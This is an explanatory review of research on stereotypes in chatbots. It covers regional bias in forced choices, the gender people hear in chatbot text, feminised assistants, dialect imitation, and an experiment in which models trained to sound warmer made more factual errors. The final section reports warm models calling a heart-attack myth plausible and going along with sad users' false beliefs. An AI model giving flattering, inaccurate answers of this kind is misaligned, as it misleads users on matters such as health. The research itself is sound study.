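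Regions that scored higher for competence tended to score lower for warmth, much as in human stereotypes of many groups. The correlation ranged from −0.56 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to −0.16 for GPT-5.4, and was statistically significant for every model except GPT-5.4. In W&C-Sent the relationship was positive, because writers who liked a politician praised both qualities.

The models' rankings matched more closely for competence (average correlation 0.88) than for warmth (0.76). A likely reason is that wealth is an easy cue for judging competence. Across the 31 mainland regions, competence scores correlated with the size of the regional economy at 0.81 on average, compared with −0.33 for warmth. This resembles the strong link between status and competence in people's views of social groups. The name of a rich province suggests status more directly than a sentence about somebody's emails does.

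These scores measure how models portray other people, not their users. A chatbot that described people from poorer regions as friendly but less capable could spread that stereotype to anyone who asked. Di and colleagues did not survey people in China, so we can't tell whether the models exaggerate existing stereotypes or repeat them.

### Forced choices between identical people

Di and colleagues then tested whether the models would treat individuals differently. In nine tasks, each model had to choose between two people who differed only in where they came from. Each task paired every region with every other region in both orders, which makes 9 × 34 × 33 = 10,098 questions per model. A region's score for a task is the share of its comparisons in which the model chose the person from that region.

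The choices were consistent. The standard deviation of these scores was between 0.21 and 0.30. Random choices would give about 0.06, and a model that ranked all 34 regions and always chose the higher one would give the maximum, 0.30. When GPT-5.4 had to recommend one of two equally qualified students for an exchange programme, it always chose the student from Hong Kong and never the one from Shanxi.

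However, the models could not answer that the two people were equal, because the instructions told them to choose "even if the two students appear equally suitable". A model that would otherwise have called it a tie has to pick someone, and any rule it applies consistently, even a trivial one, will produce a large spread. The scores therefore show the order of a model's preferences but not their strength. Allowing ties, or having the model assess each candidate separately, would better test what happens when an employer or a university uses such a model.

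The tasks also differ in how closely they resemble unequal treatment. In five of the nine, the model makes a prediction. In the three tasks about work, it predicts which of two people is more likely to have a job such as cleaner or lawyer. Choosing the person from a richer region as the likelier lawyer could be a reasonable guess about the labour market, and it doesn't deny anyone a job. In the other four, the model picks the person it would favour as an exchange student, a romantic partner, a project partner, or someone to trust with an important matter. These choices are closer to discrimination, although no real person gained or lost anything.

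In those four tasks, a model's choices did not always follow its stated stereotypes. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored people from Xinjiang higher for trustworthiness (3.5) than people from Beijing (3.0). But when it had to choose whom to trust with an important matter, it chose the person from Beijing in 94% of comparisons and the person from Xinjiang in none.

GLM-5.2's choices departed from its competence scores in the opposite direction. It rated people from Beijing 5.0 for capability and people from Tibet 2.7, yet in the exchange-student task it chose the student from Tibet in 97% of comparisons and the one from Beijing in 15%. It may have favoured students from poorer regions to make up for disadvantages, although the question described the candidates as equally qualified. An auditor who looked only at the capability scores would have expected discrimination against the Tibetan student, not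 in that student's favour.

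## The gender people hear in chatbot text

Chatbot answers that sound more human also tend to score as more feminine, yet few people describe the chatbot they use as female. Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 UK adults in December 2025 for *Large Language Models in the UK*. Among those who used a chatbot at least weekly, 46.6% perceived it as ungendered, 25.1% as more male than female and 15.7% as more female than male. Most of the rest presumably chose "both" or "unsure", the other two options.

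Synthetic voices probably don't explain the tendency to perceive chatbots as male. Of these weekly users, 86.6% mainly used text, and those who listened to replies used a female voice more often than a male one (34.4% versus 26.9%). About three quarters also left the tone settings unchanged, so their answers mostly concern the chatbots' default style.

Verasight's *Most Americans say ChatGPT has no gender* reported a different result in the same month. In its poll of 1,000 American adults, 81.6% said that ChatGPT has no gender, 7.3% called it female and 5.3% called it male. The two surveys are compatible because Verasight asked what people believe ChatGPT is, while Enock and Margetts asked how users perceive their chatbots. Someone can be certain that a program has no gender and still find that it sounds like a man, and people with only a slight impression can easily pick "more male than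 female". Enock and Margetts also put their question only to people with some experience of chatbots. The gap between "female" and "male" in the American poll is too small to mean much.

### The male default

People's answers also depend on whether they can decline to choose a gender. Wong and Kim (2023), in *ChatGPT Is More Likely to Be Perceived as Male Than Female*, ran five experiments with 1,552 participants. In the first, people watched a one-minute video of ChatGPT providing information, writing text, helping with code or summarising an article. Of those who had to choose between male and female, 75% chose male. In the second experiment, some participants could also answer "neutral", and 93% of them did, while 7% chose male and nobody chose female. Only about 100 people answered this version, so the 7% was seven people. A forced choice can reveal a slight tendency to see ChatGPT as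 male, but it makes that tendency look like a firm belief.

Wong and Kim also asked 400 people to give ChatGPT a human first name, without showing them anything it had written. Of the names that participants classed as male or female, 81% were male. The most common was Chad, perhaps because it sounds like "ChatGPT", but the share was still 78% without names beginning with "Ch". Another 150 people first watched ChatGPT summarise a news article, and 85% of their gendered names were male. Some people in the first group may have remembered using ChatGPT before, but they chose male names nearly as often without being shown any of its text, so the chatbot's language can't be the main reason for the skew.

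A likelier reason is that people already tend to assume a person is male when nothing indicates their gender. *Man, You Might Look Like a Woman* describes this general tendency, which researchers have found with written descriptions, faces, bodies, hands and moving dots that represent a walking figure. It also appears with voices. In *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants* (2023), listeners rated a deliberately ambiguous voice at 3.93 on a scale from 1 (feminine) through 3 (ambiguous) to 5 (masculine). They also found it more robotic than clearly feminine or masculine voices.

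The default is not universal, though. Japanese has several words for "I", some of which suggest a man or a woman, and *Silver-Tongued and Sundry* (2024) examined how people perceived ChatGPT when it used different ones. ChatGPT seemed masculine when it used "boku" or "ore" and feminine when it used "atashi". When it used the supposedly neutral "watashi", written in Chinese characters, people tended to find it ambiguous or genderless, and those who assigned a gender leaned towards feminine.

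### Summarising an article or comforting a user

Wong and Kim reversed the tendency to see ChatGPT as male by changing the task it performed. In their last experiment, 300 people watched it either summarise text or comfort a user as a therapist might. People who watched it summarise text rated it as more male than female, as in the earlier experiments. Those who watched it give emotional support rated it as more female than male, with only 31% placing it on the male side of the scale. The two groups' average ratings differed by 0.7 points on an eight-point scale, or 0.56 standard deviations.

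Wong and Kim attribute this to stereotypes that associate competence with men and warmth with women. That is plausible, but a therapist's replies also contain warmer words than a summary. Each task had only one video, so we can't tell whether viewers responded to the task or to the chatbot's wording.

Lai and Tang (2026), in *Beyond or within the binary?*, found a similar division in interviews in China with 12 daily chatbot users aged 18 to 27. The participants tended to think of a chatbot as genderless or masculine when it helped them write code or academic papers, and as female when it comforted them. One compared DeepSeek, which was good at structured outlines, to a "science/engineering guy" and Kimi, which was better at polishing prose, to a "liberal arts girl", then admitted that this was a stereotype. Another deliberately treated ChatGPT as male when she wanted to understand a man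 she had a crush on.

The study interviewed twelve people, some of whom the researchers found through personal contacts, so it can't show how common these impressions are. The interviews do raise a problem for every study of this kind, because some of the gender that researchers measure may appear only when they ask about it. One woman said she had never pictured anyone behind the chatbot until the interviewer asked, and only then realised that she expected a woman.

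### Seven levels from masculine to feminine

In *A Cracked Mirror*, Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026) varied the language of chatbots to find out how much the language itself matters. They ran the preregistered experiment in October 2026 with 1,060 US adults. Each participant had five three-minute text chats with one of three models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5. A hidden instruction specified how masculine or feminine the model's language should be, on a scale from 0 ("very masculine") to 6 ("very feminine"), but gave no examples of either. For each chat, the software randomly chose the level and a topic (sports, relationships, commuting or none).

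Participants knew they were talking to an AI and were not allowed to ask about its gender. After each chat, they rated the AI on the same scale and explained their rating. This produced 5,264 usable chats.

| Instruction to the model | Level | Average rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very masculine | 0 | 1.76 | 1.44 |
| Moderately masculine | 1 | 1.98 | 1.36 |
| Slightly masculine | 2 | 2.27 | 1.40 |
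| Neither masculine nor feminine | 3 | 2.73 | 1.30 |
| Slightly feminine | 4 | 3.52 | 1.34 |
| Moderately feminine | 5 | 3.88 | 1.45 |
| Very feminine | 6 | 4.27 | 1.49 |

The averages rise at every step, so a single line of instruction was enough to change the gender people heard. But the averages span only 2.5 points, compared with 6 for the instructions. On average, people rated even the "very feminine" partners close to "slightly feminine".

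Individual ratings also varied widely. Based on the table, the instruction accounts for about 30% of the variation in ratings. If the ratings followed bell curves, a randomly chosen "very feminine" chat would be rated more feminine than a "very masculine" one about 89% of the time. A "moderately masculine" chat would be rated more feminine than a "very masculine" one 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

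The compression towards the midpoint has several possible causes. The models may have expressed their assigned gender only mildly, especially in messages of at most 200 characters. Participants may have disagreed with each other, so that strong ratings in opposite directions averaged out. Some were reluctant to judge by stereotypes. The scale also contributes, because ratings of a "very masculine" partner can differ from that label only in the feminine direction. Fadaei and colleagues point out that the label in the instruction is not a correct answer against which to judge participants' ratings.

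Participants rated the "neither" chats slightly masculine on average, at 2.73. This lean is only about a fifth of a standard deviation, but it is more than five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The median rating was exactly 3, so the typical answer was still "neither".

This lean disappears at the ends of the scale, where the averages are almost equally far from the midpoint (1.24 below and 1.27 above). Moving from "neither" to "slightly feminine" raised the average by 0.79, while moving to "slightly masculine" lowered it by only 0.46. That difference would make sense if plain language already counted as a little masculine, so that a slightly masculine style didn't stand out. Fadaei and colleagues link the lean to feminist accounts of masculinity as the unmarked norm, but their experiment doesn't test that explanation against others.

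### Topics, models and listeners

The topic mattered mostly when the model had a masculine instruction. With all three models, partners who talked about sports then seemed the most masculine and those who talked about relationships the least, with commuting and free conversation in between. The topic made less difference as the instructions became more feminine, perhaps because words like "sweetie" sound feminine whatever the subject.

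The effect of the instructions also varied by model. GPT-5.5 generally sounded the least masculine when given masculine instructions, and Mistral Medium 3.5 sounded the most feminine when given strongly feminine ones. Mistral's chats also contained more exchanges (6.9 on average, against about 5 for the other two), which gave participants more text to judge. A developer who instructs a chatbot to use feminine language can therefore get a different degree of perceived femininity depending on the model.

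Women and men gave similar ratings at the extremes, but women heard the partners with milder instructions as slightly more masculine than men did. The difference for the "neither" chats was barely significant (p = 0.047), which would be weak evidence by itself, but it had the same direction at all three middle levels in all three models. The voice-assistant study also found that men rated the voices as more feminine than women did. Perhaps people notice whatever differs from their own way of talking, though neither study tested this.

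### "Sweetie", basketball and second thoughts

In the transcripts Fadaei and colleagues describe, chatbots given feminine instructions wrote longer messages, exclaimed "aww" and "oooh", and called people "darling". Participants found them warm or cheerful, but also annoying or infantilising. Chatbots given masculine instructions wrote shorter, more direct messages, which some participants found logical and others found rude. One participant thought a Claude chatbot sounded like a teenage girl, and another called a Mistral chatbot a "gym bro".

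A partner's knowledge could affect its perceived gender more than its writing style did. One participant compared a partner with "very feminine" instructions to "my husband or brother" and rated it slightly masculine because it knew about mixed martial arts. In chats about sports, people linked yoga with women and basketball with men.

Others questioned their own reasoning. One participant treated football as a sign of masculinity, then added that she was a woman and had watched a game the day before. Another chose the midpoint, 3, because "both men and women can enjoy basketball". A rating of 3 can therefore mean that the partner sounded neutral, or that it had a recognisable style the participant declined to call masculine or feminine. The researchers selected these comments as illustrations and did not count how often each kind occurred, so we don't know how much these doubts affected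 the average ratings.

### Why "neither" is not a chatbot's default voice

The 2.73 rating does not show what gender people hear in an uninstructed chatbot, because the "neither" partners had been given a description of the whole scale and asked for its middle. A model might follow that instruction by removing anything that could sound feminine, such as exclamations and terms of affection. This could make its replies terser than usual, and participants associated terse replies with men.

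The other instructions, to chat in as human-like a way as possible and to avoid formal or structured writing, also made the partners write less like ordinary chatbots, which often answer in organised paragraphs or lists. Participants also read the replies knowing that they would have to judge their partner's gender, unlike someone who asks a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet.

Measuring the default would require some chats with no instruction about gender or style, ideally on tasks people use chatbots for. Fadaei and colleagues included no such chats and warn against treating the midpoint as an unprompted baseline. The UK survey comes closer because it covered chatbots in ordinary use, but respondents reported remembered impressions that can't be traced to particular texts.

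### How more human can mean more feminine while the average sounds male

Chatbot outputs that sound more human also tend to sound more feminine, with a correlation of 0.47 on the gender score that Cheng and colleagues built. As with status, the correlation doesn't show the average level, so it can be consistent with the public hearing either no gender or a man. Suppose readers rated five chatbot answers on the scale from 0 to 6 (all numbers here are invented).

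| Answer | Human-like tone | Perceived gender (3 = neither) |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.05 | 2.4 |
| B | 0.00 | 2.9 |
| C | 0.05 | 2.3 |
| D | 0.10 | 3.1 |
| E | 0.15 | 2.8 |

The correlation in this table is also 0.47. Femininity ratings rise with human-like tone, averaging 2.95 for the two most human-like answers and 2.65 for the two least human-like. But the overall average is 2.7, on the masculine side, and only answer D is on the feminine side. Adding one point to every femininity rating would put all five answers on the feminine side and leave the correlation unchanged.

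The example assumes that the gender score matches readers' judgments, and it may not. Readers might not call a text with a score of zero neutral. The students who checked the score had only two labels to choose from, and Wong and Kim's experiments show how much such a choice can hide. The score and readers may also differ on length. Texts with high femininity scores tended to have fewer words, while the feminine partners in the chat experiment wrote longer messages. These findings don't strictly contradict each other, since every message in the experiment was short, but they suggest that readers may judge gender by affection, while the score partly detects casual conversation.

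Text can also sound human without sounding feminine. Fadaei and colleagues told all the partners to be as human-like as possible, including the one that came across as a "gym bro". The correlation describes the text chatbots usually produce, which is rarely gruff.

Readers judge a chatbot's gender by its expertise and subject matter as well as its tone. If a chatbot explains a programming error in a warm, chatty way, its tone may suggest a woman, but its expertise and subject suggest a man to a reader with the usual stereotypes. That reader may settle on neither. The gender score also responds to subject matter, but there is no reason to expect it to weigh subject against tone as a person would.

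People use chatbots more for practical tasks than for support, which probably pushes their overall impression in the same direction. In the UK survey, 64% of weekly users said they used chatbots very often for practical tasks such as writing text or looking up facts. Only 31% sought personal or emotional support from them even occasionally. If people hear a man or no gender in practical conversations and a woman in supportive ones, most will describe chatbots as male or ungendered. Wong and Kim's reversal would then be consistent with the correlation with human-like tone, since a comforting answer is usually more personal than a summary.

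Nobody has yet tested this account directly. Researchers could calculate the gender score for each partner's messages in the chat experiment and compare it with participants' ratings, holding the topic constant. They could also use the UK survey's public data to check whether people who seek emotional support are more likely to describe their chatbot as female. If they are, the national average understates how often people who confide in chatbots perceive them as female, and the worry about stereotypes applies more to those conversations than to requests for a summary.

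## Whether a chatbot's manner of speaking reinforces stereotypes

Years before ChatGPT, critics worried that voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa were strengthening stereotypes about women. According to *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*, journalists found in 2017 that the assistants, most of which had female voices, answered insults and sexual requests submissively or coyly. Siri answered one sexist insult with "I'd blush if I could", which UNESCO used as the title of a 2019 report on women and digital skills.

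### The argument about feminised assistants

UNESCO blamed the assistants' female names and submissive manner on the shortage of women on the teams that built them. According to UN News' *Are robots sexist?*, women made up 12% of AI researchers and 6% of software developers at the time. Saniye Gülser Corat, UNESCO's director of gender equality, said that the assistants' "hardwired subservience" affects how people speak to female voices and sets an example for how women respond to requests.

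*Mirages* (Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2023) quotes further criticisms from UNESCO. UNESCO argues that an assistant that tolerates harassment makes it seem acceptable, and that a female voice apologising for errors leads people to associate women with faults in software designed mostly by men. It also objects that the female-voiced assistant has to refer questions to a higher authority, who is often a man.

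These charges assume that people learn from an assistant both by practice and by example. Users give orders to an assistant that sounds like a woman, and sometimes insult it, and it stays obliging. They get used to treating a female voice this way, or come to see obliging replies as the way a woman normally responds. They may then expect the same from women, for example by assuming that a female colleague will take the minutes. If they don't, the habit only makes them rude to a machine. Women and girls could also learn from the assistant's example that other people expect them to oblige.

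*Alexa, Google, Siri* (Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2021) adopts UNESCO's argument and provides evidence on whether users think of the assistants as women. It counts the pronouns people used for three assistants in about 39,000 online reviews and forum posts. "She" and "her" made up 70% to 77% of the pronouns for Alexa, depending on the website, and 81% for Siri. For Google Assistant, which has a female voice by default but no human name, the share was 37% in app reviews and 11% on Reddit. Saying "she" doesn't prove that someone imagines a woman, since people also call ships "she", and Amazon's guidelines use the word for Alexa. But the gap between the assistants suggests that a human name matters a great deal.

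The assistants' wording was hardly feminine. Abercrombie and colleagues asked each assistant 100 questions, such as whether it had children, and compared the words in its answers with lists of female and male words such as "aunt" and "uncle". The answers were closer to the female words by only 0.002 to 0.010 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1. They were also only slightly closer to the lines of female film characters than to those of male ones (0.80 against 0.77 for Siri).

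The case against Siri and Alexa therefore rests mainly on their names and voices. ChatGPT has no human name, people mostly read its answers, and relatively few describe it as female. The argument applies to text chatbots only if their wording makes readers imagine a woman serving them. Cheng and colleagues think it can, because outputs that sound most human also tend to sound more feminine and lower in status.

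Cheng and colleagues cite Bender's *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of ‘AI’* (2024) for the claim that human-like machines reinforce stereotypes. The essay is about dehumanisation. Its argument about stereotypes concerns race, and it doesn't discuss feminised assistants. Drawing on Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, Bender argues that English-speaking culture portrays AI as white, partly through chatbots with white-coded ways of speaking. Cave and Dihal argue that it does so because it links intelligence, professionalism and power with white people. They also suspect that the white people who dominate the AI workforce are designing servants that would spare them contact with people who aren't white.

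If Bender is right, a chatbot can reinforce stereotypes by sounding authoritative as well as by sounding servile. Making it less deferential might weaken the association between women and service but strengthen the one between white people and expertise.

### People apply stereotypes to machines

Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and Nancy Green argued in 1997 that people apply gender stereotypes to computers that speak. Designers have since used such stereotypes to justify choosing female voices. According to *A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants* (2022), a common justification was that people find women's voices gentler, kinder and more caring. UNESCO fears that the resulting products will in turn shape the stereotype.

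In two studies, Pinelli, Sarda and Bry (2023), in *How Can I Help You?*, found that people think even a chatbot with no gender should be more masculine in stereotypically male situations and more feminine in stereotypically female ones. The strength of this tendency depended on participants' hostile sexism (open antagonism towards women) but not on their benevolent sexism (flattering but patronising attitudes).

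Users' abuse of machines also differs with the machine's apparent gender. *The Impact of Pedagogical Agents' Gender on Academic Learning* describes a study by Antonella De Angeli and Sheryl Brahnam in which a female virtual character received violent sexual propositions and rape threats. A male character received only a few propositions, none of them violent. In a similar study with several pairs of characters, the female ones received more sexual talk, swearing and comments on their looks.

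In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2024), 402 people played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Both do well if both cooperate, but each can do better by defecting against a partner who cooperates. Before choosing, participants saw a label describing their partner as a human or a bot and as male, female, non-binary or without a gender. They also predicted what the partner would do.

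| | Female | Male | Non-binary | No gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated with a human | 62.2% | 39.1% | 52.5% | 49.0% |
| Cooperated with a bot | 55.0% | 40.3% | 47.5% | 48.5% |
| Expected the partner to cooperate | 73% | 40% | 66% | 61% |
| Defected anyway, among those who expected cooperation | 28% | 28% | 34% | 31% |

The last two rows combine humans and bots and are calculated from percentages that Bazazi and colleagues report. Participants cooperated more with female than with male partners, by 23 percentage points for humans and 15 for bots. A gender label alone therefore led people to treat bots somewhat as they treat men and women, though the difference was smaller.

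Bazazi and colleagues emphasise that people exploited female partners, defecting when they expected cooperation. Of the participants who defected against a female partner, 48.6% expected her to cooperate, compared with 18.4% of those who defected against a male one, and this motive was most common against female bots. But participants also expected female partners to cooperate far more often, so they had more opportunities to exploit them. Among participants who expected cooperation, 28% defected, whether the partner was female or male. So in the combined data for bots and humans, the gender labels affected trust, with no sign that people were more willing to exploit female partners. The pattern for female bots alone could differ, since exploitation explained more of the defections against bots (40.6%) than against humans (29.5%).

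This experiment is good evidence that people apply gender stereotypes to a machine with a gender label. But the bots in the game never said anything, so it doesn't test whether a machine's language has the same effect.

### Do people carry the lesson over to women?

Applying a stereotype to a machine does not necessarily strengthen the stereotype. A man who thinks of women as helpers may order Alexa about because of that belief without coming to hold it more strongly. UNESCO could reply that stereotypes survive partly because people keep acting on them and nobody objects. That is plausible, but it would mean only that assistants help maintain a stereotype, not that they strengthen it.

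Bazazi and colleagues mention that stereotypes could carry over from people to machines or vice versa, but they measured only how participants treated their partners in the game. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to either a feminine, deferential text chatbot or a different one and then measured how they thought about or treated women, so we don't know whether there is an effect or how large it is.

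A good experiment would vary a chatbot's femininity and deference separately, because the argument is about their combination. If deferential chatbots made people more demanding towards everybody, regardless of the chatbot's apparent gender, the problem would be general rudeness rather than a stereotype about women. Researchers could ask participants to assign work in a mixed-gender team, both right after the last chat and some weeks later, and record who gets the dull jobs.

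The experiment would also have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between two groups, researchers need roughly 16 / 0.1² = 1,600 people in each. A difference that small would hardly matter for any one user, but it could matter across everyone who uses chatbots. Testing whether femininity changes the effect of deference would take more people.

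### Can wording alone change beliefs?

In the absence of such an experiment, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, June 2026) offers an indirect test. The study examined whether people's views of AI change when a text describes AI in human terms. Its analysis covers 815 people in the United States. Most read seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems, in one of two versions. In the version that used human terms, for example, models "behave in ways" that established theories cannot explain, while in the other they "exhibit patterns". A smaller group read articles that warned of catastrophic risks from AI.

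Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace human workers, how well safety testing works and whether AI is good for society. Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that an effect is absent.

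When the researchers combined the two technologies, the evidence favoured no difference between the human-like and plain versions on 12 of 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. The evidence from the articles on language models alone was weaker. It favoured no difference on seven outcomes, was inconclusive on five and weakly favoured an effect on one. The warnings, by contrast, clearly made people more negative about AI's impact on society. The data were about 147,000 times as probable if the articles had an effect as if they had none. So a single session of reading could change people's views, but whether the wording was human-like or plain made little or no difference.

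This finding makes it less likely that a few human-sounding phrases quickly change what people believe. It is weaker evidence about stereotypes, because Hou and colleagues varied how articles described AI, not how a chatbot spoke, and measured beliefs about AI, not about women. They note that small effects could build up over time, and UNESCO's argument depends on repeated exposure. Someone who uses an obliging assistant every day for years gets far more exposure than someone who reads three articles.

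### Chatbots that write in a minority's dialect

A style can also suggest that the speaker belongs to an ethnic or sexual minority. *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025) studied how members of two minorities respond when a language model writes the way they do. The participants were 498 Black Americans who spoke African American English (also called African American Language) and 487 LGBTQ+ people who used Queer slang.

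Each participant watched two short videos, one of people passing a basketball and one of a card trick, and answered questions about details that are easy to miss, such as the colour of a watch. They got suggestions in standard American English for one video and in their own dialect or slang for the other. They could accept each suggestion or work out the answer themselves. Reliance was measured as the share of suggestions they accepted.

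Participants received suggestions that GPT-4 had translated in advance, rather than chatting with a live model. GPT-4 had been told to imitate celebrities, such as RuPaul for the Queer slang, and other participants had checked that the results sounded right. Each suggestion combined a friendly phrase with a moderately confident one but left out the answer, so that people would respond to the manner of speaking rather than to how plausible the answer seemed.

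Basoah and colleagues expected people to trust and rely on the agent that spoke like them. The table shows which agent scored higher on each measure and by how many standard deviations.

| Measure | African American English speakers | Queer slang speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Standard English (0.12) | No significant difference (0.08) |
| Trust | Standard English (0.19) | No significant difference (0.03) |
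| Satisfaction | Standard English (0.20) | No significant difference (0.07) |
| Frustration | African American English (0.21) | Queer slang (0.25) |
| Social presence | No significant difference (0.05) | Queer slang (0.23) |
| Overall preference | Standard English (0.44) | No significant difference (0.01) |

Social presence is the feeling of connection with the agent. According to the paper's summary, both groups relied more on standard English, but the difference for Queer slang speakers was not significant (p = 0.09). The results cover only the roughly 400 people in each group who thought the agent had used their dialect or slang successfully. Excluding those who found it unconvincing probably made the results more favourable to the dialect and slang agents.

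Queer slang speakers felt more connected with the slang agent, on average, but did not trust or rely on it more. Those who felt a stronger connection did tend to rely on it more (r = 0.26). But because the slang did not increase average reliance, this correlation may only mean that people who liked the agent both rated it well and used it. A style that makes people feel close to a chatbot therefore may not make them depend on its answers.

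The two groups also differed in how they explained their preferences. Among Queer slang speakers, 32% of comments expressed positive emotions about the slang agent, such as "I enjoy being called diva!" Only 4% of comments from African American English speakers did so about the agent that used their dialect. Basoah and colleagues suggest that this is because many people learn African American English at home as their first language, whereas most pick up Queer slang later. People may find it harder to enjoy an imitation of the way their family speaks.

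### The charge of appropriation

Basoah and colleagues suggest that a chatbot writing in African American English can seem to appropriate Black culture. In their account, the right to use such a dialect depends on belonging to the community it comes from, and an outsider who adopts it can seem to mock that community or claim to be part of it. A chatbot cannot belong to the community, so a more accurate imitation would not remove the objection. One participant disliked the idea of AI using the dialect "especially if it is being programmed by someone who isn't Black".

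The objection is stronger because speakers of the dialect can be penalized for using it. Deas and McKeown found that language models associate African American Language in a user's messages with lower competence. A company could thus market a chatbot as relatable for using the dialect while the underlying model associates the dialect's real speakers with lower competence.

However, participants' comments give only limited support to the idea that appropriation was the main reason for preferring standard English. Among African American English speakers, 1.4% of comments called the dialect agent disrespectful and 3.4% called it unnatural. Many more described the standard agent as easy to understand (15.6%) or formal (11.6%). Queer slang speakers, who had no overall preference, complained of disrespect more often (5.3%). Many African American English speakers may have wanted a computer to answer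 factual questions in the style they were used to. The questions were also in standard English, so the dialect agent's replies did not match them.

Some participants shared the common prejudice against their own dialect. One wrote that the standard English agent sounded like "an intelligent being" while the dialect agent seemed not to know proper English. Basoah and colleagues see such comments as a sign of the privileged position of standard English. People's preferences may come from the same prejudice, so what they prefer may not be what is fair to them.

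Appropriation can wrong people even if it doesn't change anyone's beliefs about them. To find out whether a chatbot that imitates African American English strengthens stereotypes, researchers would have to show it to people outside the community and measure their beliefs about Black people afterwards. Basoah and colleagues tested only speakers of the dialect, so we can't tell from their experiment whether it does.

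### Would a neutral style be better?

A developer might try to avoid stereotypes by making a chatbot sound neutral, but people often hear a gender anyway. Abercrombie and colleagues point out in *Mirages* that listeners assigned a gender even to Q, a voice assistant with a supposedly genderless voice. When Fadaei and colleagues told models to write in a way that was neither masculine nor feminine, readers found the text slightly masculine on average. A style meant to be neutral could therefore replace the stereotype of the female servant with the equally old one of the male expert.

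Abercrombie and colleagues (2021) suggest making servile assistants male by default, and other researchers have proposed choosing the voice at random. If people learn to expect service from the gender whose voice obliges them, a male default should teach them to expect it from men, and a random choice should favour neither gender. But people may take a servile female voice as confirmation of what they already believe about women, and dismiss a servile male one as just a machine. Nobody seems to have tested this either.

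Removing feminine or warm language could also devalue it. If developers cut thanks, hedges and friendly questions because they sound feminine and low in status, they endorse the view that competent speakers don't talk that way. Women who do could then seem less professional. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge a related danger in measuring human-like tone, because norms of language can influence whom society treats as fully human. They note that work in disability studies challenges common ideas of human-like speech. A person who speaks in a flat or formal way might get a low HumT score, which would not make them less human.

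The same problem arises with dialect. A chatbot that writes only standard English avoids appropriation, but it also supports the idea that experts speak standard English. Abercrombie and colleagues add in *Mirages* that people whose way of speaking a system handles badly must either change how they speak or go without its benefits. Developers can solve that part of the problem without having the chatbot imitate a dialect, because it can understand African American English and still reply in standard English. They could let users request another style.

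To reduce gender stereotyping, developers could make chatbots less servile without making them less warm. UNESCO recommended programming assistants to discourage gender-based insults and abusive language. A chatbot can thank people, ask friendly questions and admit uncertainty, and still tell a user who insults it to stop. That would correct the behaviour that caused the outrage in 2017.

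## Training models to sound warmer

Training a chatbot to sound warmer can make it less accurate. In an experiment published in *Nature* in April 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues compared five models with copies trained to sound warmer, to test whether the training changed more than tone. When asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, most language models reply that this is a myth. One of the warmer models called coughing "an interesting response" and added that "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

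### Making a warm copy

Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online, split equally among factual questions, creative writing, code, advice and refusals. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 answers in a warmer style without changing their content or accuracy, and checked 50 of the results. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o, Llama-8B, Llama-70B, Qwen-32B and Mistral-Small on the rewritten answers.

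The models' scores on SocioT's warmth measure rose steeply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so the researchers tested the versions from after the second pass. Human raters also noticed the difference in warmth, so the higher scores didn't come only from the measure's bias towards short texts.

### How many more mistakes?

Both versions of each model answered 500 general-knowledge questions (TriviaQA), 500 questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), 500 medical questions (MedQA) and 125 questions about conspiracy theories and similar falsehoods (Disinfo). GPT-4o graded the answers. On a sample, it agreed with two human graders 90% and 86% of the time.

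The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The warm models' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. After adjusting for task and model, Ibrahim and colleagues estimated an average increase of 7.43 points.

Their abstract, however, reports increases of "+10 to +30 percentage points", well above any of these averages. The article doesn't explain the range, but Ibrahim and colleagues' preprint gives results for each model and 18 kinds of prompt. Some prompts contained only the question, while others added a remark about the user's mood, relationship with the chatbot or reasons for asking. Each kind came with and without a false belief. The table shows the rise in error rate, in percentage points, for some of these conditions, averaged over the four tasks.

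| Model | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Llama-8B | 0.2 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |

The increase reached 10 points in only about a third of the 90 combinations of model and prompt, and most of those involved Qwen-32B or Mistral-Small. For GPT-4o, the most accurate of the five models, the increase was about 2 to 8 points. The abstract's range therefore describes the worse cases, not typical ones.

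The press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026), turns the abstract's percentage-point range into "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes", which is a relative increase. Qwen-32B's error rate on plain questions rose from 17.3% to 27.0%, an increase of 9.7 percentage points but 56% more mistakes. The average relative increase across the four tasks was 60%, so the press release understates it. The abstract overstates the typical increase in percentage points.

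### Sad users and false beliefs

When users wrote something like "I'm feeling down about everything lately", the gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points on average. It shrank to 5.2 points when they expressed admiration for the chatbot, and did not change significantly when they were angry or happy, or when they said they felt close to it.

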